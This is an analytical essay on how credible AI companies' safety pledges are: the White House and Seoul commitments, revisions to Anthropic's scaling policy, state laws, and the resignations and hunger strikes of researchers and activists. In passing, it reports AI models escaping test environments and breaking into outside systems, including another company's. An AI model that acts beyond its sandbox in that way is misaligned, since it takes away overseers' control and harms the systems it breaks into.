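| Who signed? | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed by nine others | 16 companies at first, including the leading American developers, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| What must they do? | Test models before release, protect them from theft and report on their abilities and risks | Set limits on risk, and stop if they cannot keep a model within them | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee |
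| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though companies publish their own frameworks | An auditor and the company's own board |
| What is the penalty? | None | None | None |

The 2023 set contains eight commitments. Companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on significant new models, study AI's harms to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

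The July 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A company whose models were no more powerful than GPT-4 had therefore promised nothing about them. In September 2023 the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

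The Seoul commitments came closer to a promise to slow down. Each company agreed to decide which risks would be intolerable and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below limits that it chose itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, counts 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. If their count is complete, at least four of the 16 original signatories were a year late.

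### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two of the researchers independently answered each question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

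OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, but it had signed only in July 2024. The average was 53.3 percent.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. Eight companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing information with the government. Labelling of AI-generated media had the highest average, 92 percent, but many companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models.

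A zero does not prove that a company broke its pledge. The company may have kept its security measures secret, sometimes for good reason, and it had not promised to publish most of this evidence. But the scoring was generous about vague promises. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

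The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. For example, all 16 described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on each commitment after about six months and say what they changed because of it. Without such reports, observers could not tell from a signature whether a company would keep nearly all of its promises or almost none.

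### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models. A Google manager said that the release was "experimental" and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But paying subscribers could already use it, and everyone else could within days. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, which critics found thin, and a fuller one later that month.

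On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety results and to name the outside bodies that tested each model. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

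Anyone could see that the card was missing, so the possible breach was unusually easy to detect. Google and its critics could still disagree about whether it was a breach, because the pledges set no publication date and left unclear whether they covered experimental releases. The lawmakers could penalise Google only through bad publicity, and the model had been available for five months by the time they wrote.

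Google may well have tested the model properly and only been slow to write up the results. But publishing a report on time is one of the easiest promises for an AI company to keep, and Google launched the model without one. A rival would therefore have little reason to rely on a promise from Google to give up something valuable, such as a lead, if that promise were no better enforced.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

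Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of the kind that the Seoul signatories later promised. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI safety levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Under the policy, Anthropic would stop making its models more capable or delay releasing new ones if its ability to build such models outpaced its safeguards.

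Specific commitments gave this pledge substance. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power used in its training grew fourfold, and stop training if the tests showed warning signs before the next safeguards were ready. It would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its board had to approve any changes to the policy, after consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The policy allowed for looser rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe.

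Anthropic then revised the policy several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if any other developer is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| May 2025 | The security standard for the third level no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
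| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pledge to pause |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it remains free to pause |

Some of these changes came just as the promises were about to take effect. Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put third-level safeguards into effect. It justified the change by saying that the threats in question did not depend much on theft by insiders.

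The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it "would strongly consider pausing".

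A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is already helping to double the pace of progress. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached that point and how its rivals compare. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous.

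### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues in the policy that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons when it announced the rewrite. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, so the results did little to persuade others of the danger. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security that could withstand the most capable states, might be impossible for a single company.

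Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. They were unhappy about the change at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They came to think it was better to be open about a promise the company would probably not have kept. They also welcomed the company's new duty to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, although Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

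The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety pledges were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times.

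Karnofsky also argued that people should judge each change on its merits, because companies will be afraid to correct bad policies if every revision counts as a betrayal. That is reasonable for a safety manual, which should improve as its writers learn more. But a rival that slows down because of a company's promise needs to know that the company won't drop it when it becomes hard to keep.

### A promise that its author can rewrite

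In the game between the two companies, suppose company A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and has pledged to slow. If its rival slows too, A gets 4 by slowing and 5 by racing, so it does better by breaking the pledge. A penalty of 2 for breaking it would reduce the payoff from racing to 3, and A would slow.

Now suppose that A can publish a new version of its pledge without the promise, and that the bad publicity lowers its payoff by 0.5. If it does this and then races, it gets 4.5, which is more than 4. The size of the penalty for a breach makes no difference, because A never commits one. The rival can work this out on the day A makes the pledge, so the pledge is weak from the start.

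Rewriting a pledge takes effort and can damage a company's reputation. Anthropic needed its board's approval, published its reasons and lost the trust of people who had defended it. A company could make a pledge stronger by making it harder to change, for example by giving an outside body a veto or announcing changes six months in advance. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a rival that had relied on the old version could learn that a pledge was gone on the same day that Anthropic stopped following it. With six months' notice, the rival could speed up first, and Anthropic would gain less from abandoning the pledge.

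The rewrite is poor evidence that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. A company with stag hunt payoffs gets 0 if it slows while its rival races and 2 if it races too, so it would also want to get out of an unconditional promise once it expected others to race. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with those payoffs, but a company that had never meant to pause could have given the same one. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which its own pause would let less careful developers take over, had "not yet arisen" when it dropped the pledge. Observers never found out whether it would have kept its word. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. By then, it had no general pledge to do so.

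### The White House Accord

The Accord came closer to creating common knowledge than almost any other signal. Trump gathered the companies' leaders around one table at the White House, in front of reporters, and then published the one-page text with their signatures, so everyone who signed could see who else had signed.

They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

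1. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure that its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too.
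4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The warning about break-ins came soon after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

None of these commitments requires a company to train or release models more slowly. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is almost the opposite of a joint plan. The audits could catch a careless company, but the auditors report to that company's board, so its rivals may never learn the results.

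An insincere company would have had little reason to refuse to sign the White House accord. The six companies had already adopted several of its measures, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Refusing would have meant offending the president in public. Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in 2023.

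The people involved disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei, who had signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and two months later he published his own principles for AI legislation. A rival therefore couldn't tell from the Accord whether the signatories expected to do more or thought they had already done enough.

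A moral obligation can influence people who care about their reputation or their conscience, but it has the least influence on the companies that a careful rival most needs to worry about. The Trump administration had a separate voluntary arrangement for the government to review frontier models. Three weeks before the Accord, advocacy groups complained in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the arrangement's rules were confidential. Reviews under confidential rules might make individual models safer, but they cannot reassure a competitor that does not know what the rules require.

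### When a pledge becomes law

The signatories of the Accord accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into law. California had already made safety frameworks a legal requirement through SB 53, in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

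These laws set deadlines, empower an official to investigate and impose a penalty, all of which the voluntary pledges lacked. Under SB 53, Google would have had to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by the day of release. It might still have argued that an experimental release didn't count, since the law exempts models shared mainly for evaluation, but a court could have settled the question. SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so they can now be penalised for some statements that used to be cheap talk.

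Once a promise becomes a legal duty, keeping it is weaker evidence of good intentions, because an indifferent company will also comply to avoid the fine. But rivals then have less need to know each other's intentions. If the penalty is large enough to make racing unprofitable, a company can expect restraint even from a competitor it distrusts.

The current penalties are far too small for that. Both laws apply their main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Neither law requires a company's framework to include a promise to pause. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it can still rewrite what the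 policy says about pausing whenever its board agrees.

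## Resignations and forfeited pay

A company can avoid most of the cost of a pledge by rewriting it, but an employee who gives up a job or shares in order to speak loses money immediately and usually can't recover it, which makes the sacrifice a sunk cost. Several AI researchers have left their companies with public warnings since 2023, and a few protesters have risked their health in hunger strikes. The researchers' departures differ greatly in how much they cost, and therefore in how much they prove.

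### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Hinton told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. He has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

He gave up little by leaving. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He was also well off, since Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013. Someone in his position might have retired that same month even if he saw no danger in AI. He had no obvious grievance against Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

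The better reason to believe Hinton is that his warning reflected badly on his own achievements. He had spent his career on the neural networks behind modern AI, and he told the newspaper that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He left Google so that he could discuss the danger freely. If one of the most eminent people in the field felt unable to do that as an employee, outsiders could conclude very little from the silence of junior colleagues who stayed.

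### The agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk equity that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million and that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

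Kokotajlo's departure is the cleanest test of the four. He was leaving anyway, so his only choice was whether to sign and keep his shares or refuse and risk losing them in order to speak. Someone with nothing important to say would have signed. Even if he thought OpenAI was only 50 percent likely to take the shares, his expected loss from refusing would have been $850,000. A grievance could also have led him to refuse, but only if acting on it was worth a large part of his wealth to him. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, which was an unlikely way to make up such a loss.

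Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the condition and released most former employees from their promises. This outcome does not weaken the signal, which depends on what Kokotajlo expected to lose when he refused. According to the blogger Gwern, the change of terms was incomplete, because in July 2025 OpenAI could still forbid former employees to sell their shares.

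### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that people have already earned.
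2. Employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should let current and former employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Two months later, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research about the risks of general AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

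The letter's demands would make each warning less convincing, because employees would risk less by speaking, but they would also make silence more informative. Suppose half of a company's employees are seriously worried. If speaking could ruin them, perhaps 2 percent of the worried employees speak, and none of the others do. Anyone who speaks is then certain to be worried, but a silent employee is still almost 50 percent likely to be worried too. Now suppose that speaking carries little risk, so that 60 percent of the worried employees speak, along with 10 percent of the others, who have a grievance or want attention. A speaker is now only 86 percent likely to be worried, but the likelihood for a silent employee falls to 31 percent. Outsiders learn much more about the workforce as a whole, although no single speaker is as persuasive as Kokotajlo was.

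### Coxon leaves two months early

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

The whistleblower in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) left after four months at Anthropic, where employees' shares vest only after six. Axios gave no value for his shares, but Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who merely wanted to change jobs would have had a strong reason to stay another two months.

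The sacrifice also counters the suspicion, familiar from 2023, that such warnings are advertising. Coxon pointed out that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear. The shares also gave him some interest in damaging Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI at least as severely.

Attention is harder to rule out as a motive. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and that he was considering a career in independent commentary. The public might have lost interest by November, so someone seeking fame might also have left in September. But Coxon could hardly have counted on fame. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a similar warning, his post reached only about a million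 views in two days.

Coxon could have been sincere and still wrong. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited him for giving up the shares but complained that he offered no documents, incidents or proposals that anyone could act on. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would under pressure.

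His most useful testimony was about other people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately". If he was right, they were falsifying their preferences, and the public was underestimating how worried they were. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

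A company that only wanted to win could tell its employees the same thing, and a former employee could not promise rivals that Anthropic would slow down.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also said the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models.

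### Why Coxon's warning spread

More senior people had said much the same before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted a statement accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His post drew 6.1 million views by Lichtenberg's count, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

Coxon's forfeited shares cannot explain how widely his post spread at first. It already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported on 9 September that he had given up the shares, so most of the early readers probably didn't know. Giving up the shares may have affected how seriously people took him later.

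Coxon himself credited timing. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Coxon's readers had just seen a small example of an AI system out of control, which readers in 2023 had to imagine. Lichtenberg also emphasises public anger about data centres, which a majority had come to oppose early in 2026. That anger may have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, though it was mostly about electricity bills and land.

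Two serving Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's account, which probably helped too, because readers might otherwise have dismissed him as one unhappy employee. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote within a day that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

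Chance may have mattered as much as any of this. Lichtenberg cites the work of Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. An early boost from an algorithm or a few popular accounts can start one, whether the claim is true or false. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was better informed than Leike or Hinton. But it did make his warning a bigger public event than theirs, since politicians and executives could assume that nearly everyone they dealt with had heard of it.

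In the following days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. By the middle of the month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that they did so after Coxon resigned. But before Coxon spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just said that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon may have hastened the executives' response, but the order of events is not enough to establish that he caused it.

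### Robinson and the safety reports

David Robinson announced in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that he had left OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

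His complaint was more specific than Coxon's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Outsiders can check part of this claim against the incidents OpenAI discloses.

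The amount Robinson gave up is not public. After so long at OpenAI he had presumably earned a good deal of equity, and since 2024 the company had promised not to take equity from critics. Someone with savings who did not fear for humanity could also have afforded to leave. His essay in a national magazine and the broadcast interviews that followed are also consistent with a wish for attention. OpenAI had recently dismissed three other safety researchers over an alleged leak, but the press reported no connection with his departure.

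Like Hinton, though, he was criticising something he had helped to build, since his own reports had accompanied the launches. Matias (2026) described him as one of the most pragmatic people he knew and took his departure as a sign that nobody could fix the problem from inside. This is a friend's opinion, but the reasoning is sound, because a resignation is more informative when it comes from someone who has long preferred to work within an organisation than from someone who was always likely to quit.

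### Whether to leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow. *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) is addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio admits that for years he avoided the thought that his research could do harm because he wanted to continue it, and suggests that employees at the leading companies may be making the same mistake. He argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing the race enough, because such work sometimes conflicts with their main aim of shipping the next model more easily.

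Bengio had an interest in the outcome. He invited readers to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. LawZero had just secured more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. He also acknowledged that employees have a real reason to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public.

Another argument for staying is that someone less careful may take the job. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes many safety researchers as caught between this fear and the fear of taking part in enormous harm. Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of general AI had left. Their departures signalled to outsiders that something was wrong, but also left fewer people inside to object to a dangerous launch.

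The strength of this argument depends on the job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who was making its models more capable, so even a less careful replacement does little extra damage. But the models may advance just as fast, with weaker checks, after a safety researcher leaves. Bengio's call is therefore most persuasive for safety staff whose advice the company ignores when it conflicts with a launch.

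Benton left Anthropic in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems. He thinks the public will not support a slowdown while it cannot see what companies are building. Anthropic lost a careful person, but he still works in the field. However, an outside assessor can see only what companies show or the law makes them disclose.

Staying has another drawback, because outsiders may take it as an endorsement. People ask why safety researchers still work at AI companies if they think the danger is so great. Hubinger partly answered this by speaking up without leaving. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but judged the risk from current models low. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

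Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read this as either a blunder or fear marketing, with Anthropic's stock market listing only weeks away. But a marketing department would be unlikely to announce that the company doesn't know how to control what it is trying to build. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouched for his sincerity and said he had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in it.

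Hubinger gave up less than Coxon, and speaking may have been fairly safe for him. Coxon told TIME that people at Anthropic debated these risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded (*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). But Hubinger offered current knowledge of the company's work, which people gradually lose after they leave. Outsiders need to hear from both current and former employees, and they can trust current employees only as far as the company lets them speak.

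Coxon also told TIME that, before he left, many colleagues shared his fears. They stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen whatever they did, and thought they could best help by making their own work as safe as possible. This was reasonable for each of them alone, because a company can replace one researcher within months, though it could not easily replace several hundred at once. Whether leaving would slow anything therefore depended on how many others would leave too, and none of them had a way to find out.

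## Pledges to stop if others stop, and the employees' letter of July 2026

A worried employee or company that would lose too much by stopping alone can still make a conditional pledge, which is a promise to stop if others do. An assurance contract is a formal version, in which everyone who signs agrees to act but nobody is bound until enough others have signed. Crowdfunding websites use one when they charge backers only if the total reaches a target. Several American states have used another for presidential elections, agreeing to give their electoral votes to whoever wins the national popular vote once the states that have joined hold a majority of all electoral votes.

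An assurance contract fixes a flaw in looser pledges. Suppose two companies each announce, "We will slow down if the other company does." Both can keep racing without breaking their word, because neither has slowed down. Under an assurance contract, each company instead commits to slow down if the other signs. Once both have signed, both must slow down from an agreed date, so neither has to go first.

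### What a conditional pledge reveals

In the two-company game, each company gets 4 if both slow and 2 if both race. A sincere company, with stag hunt payoffs, would get 0 by slowing alone. If it signs an assurance contract and its rival does too, it gets 4. If the rival refuses, the sincere company keeps racing and gets 2, the same as if it hadn't signed, so signing can't leave it worse off.

The table adds a company that expects to win the race, and would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow.

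| Company | Both race | Both slow | It races, rival slows | Does it sign if cheats face a large enough penalty? | Does it sign if nobody can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has stag hunt payoffs | 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Has prisoner's dilemma payoffs | 2 | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes, then races |
| Expects to win the race | 5 | 4 | 6 | No | Yes, then races |

A company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs signs an enforceable contract because a joint slowdown is worth 4 to it and a race is worth only 2. Its rival can't tell from the signature which payoffs the company has, but doesn't need to, because the contract makes cheating worse for the company than complying. Only a company that expects to win the race refuses to sign. A signature therefore shows that a company prefers a joint slowdown to a race, which a general warning about AI does not show.

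Refusing to sign a conditional pledge can be more informative than signing it. Suppose an observer thinks it 50 percent likely that a company would prefer a joint slowdown. If 90 percent of companies with that preference would sign, and 40 percent of companies without it would too, a signature raises the probability to 69 percent and a refusal lowers it to 14 percent. Refusing to sign the pause letter of 2023 was much weaker evidence, because a chief executive who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown still had good reasons not to stop without knowing what rivals would do. A conditional pledge removes most of those reasons, because the company has to stop only if the others do.

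All of this depends on somebody checking whether companies that sign actually slow down. A company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains 1 by racing while its rival slows, so a penalty of 2 deters it only if inspectors are more than 50 percent likely to catch it. If nobody can check, all three companies sign, so a sincere company learns nothing from its rival's signature and keeps racing unless it was already two-thirds sure that the rival would slow down.

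A pledge can also fail because nobody expects enough others to sign. Suppose signing annoys investors, which lowers a sincere company's payoff by 0.3, while a joint slowdown raises it by 2. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a joint slowdown is above 15 percent. If the slowdown requires all four rivals to sign, and each is independently 60 percent likely to do so, that chance is 13 percent. The company doesn't sign, and its rivals can reason the same way.

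When a pledge's condition is unlikely to be met, companies that don't want to stop can also sign it with little risk. The company that expects to win would lose 1 if an enforceable contract took effect. If signing brings it publicity worth 0.1, it will sign as long as it thinks the contract has less than a 10 percent chance of taking effect. Organisers could make the condition easier to meet by requiring only three signatures out of five, but those three companies would then have to slow down while two rivals raced.

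A pledge can also depend on a warning sign instead of a number of signatures. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work, other developers pause theirs, and the developers investigate. The paper calls the scheme promising but warns of legal obstacles, especially antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

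Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that coordination is very hard. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the pressure to race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Those four could sign the same document, but they would still need a way to check on one another and a plan for any developer that refused to join.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

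On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet, who had flown in from Amsterdam, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025) reports that Trazzi stopped after about a week, after he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. In mid-September Sheremet and Reichstadter were still on strike. Reichstadter had gone almost two weeks without food and said he would continue until Dario Amodei agreed to meet him.

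Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives immediately and to use its resources to end the global race through negotiation. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Anthropic had not responded publicly by then. Even a sincere company could refuse the first demand, because it would have to stop alone.

In a statement reposted in Remmelt's (2025) *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". Sheremet reminded passers-by and readers that Hassabis had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

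The hunger strikes were a costly signal, because hardly anyone would go hungry for two weeks over a danger they didn't believe in. But they showed only that the strikers were sincere, and rival companies learned nothing from them about whether DeepMind or Anthropic would slow down. Reichstadter had also fasted for 14 days in 2022 to make the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency, so he may be unusually willing to fast for a cause.

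Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, thought the strikers were risking their health for very little. He wrote that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so he thought a promise from DeepMind would be useful only for communicating its position. He suggested urging the companies to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. He also argued that a hunger strike works by making its target look like a villain, and that one by strangers would lead few members of the public to see AI executives that way.

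Trazzi replied that he wasn't trying to portray Hassabis as a villain. He had chosen a promise he thought Hassabis could reasonably make, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. Another reader thought the demand was clever because the condition would never be met. DeepMind could accept it without ever having to act on it, and the campaigners would have a public statement to quote.

Samin and this reader agreed that the promise wouldn't stop the race, but disagreed about how much a statement of position was worth. A promise is weak evidence of sincerity when its condition has almost no chance of being met, since a company that didn't want to slow down could make it without expecting to have to. But DeepMind would have found it hard to explain a refusal. Once one company had made the promise, campaigners could also have asked its rivals to do the same, and each new promise would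 have made the condition slightly more likely to be met.

### Hassabis's answer at Davos

In January 2026 Hassabis came close to saying what Trazzi had asked for. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long hoped that the world's best researchers would take the final steps towards general AI together, in an international institute modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

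The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), noted that AI safety advocates had applauded this answer online, but thought it "a pretty easy thing to say" when nobody expected all the other companies to agree. Hassabis said only what he would advocate, which is not a pledge that DeepMind would stop. Chang's condition also covered every country, whereas Trazzi's had covered only the major companies.

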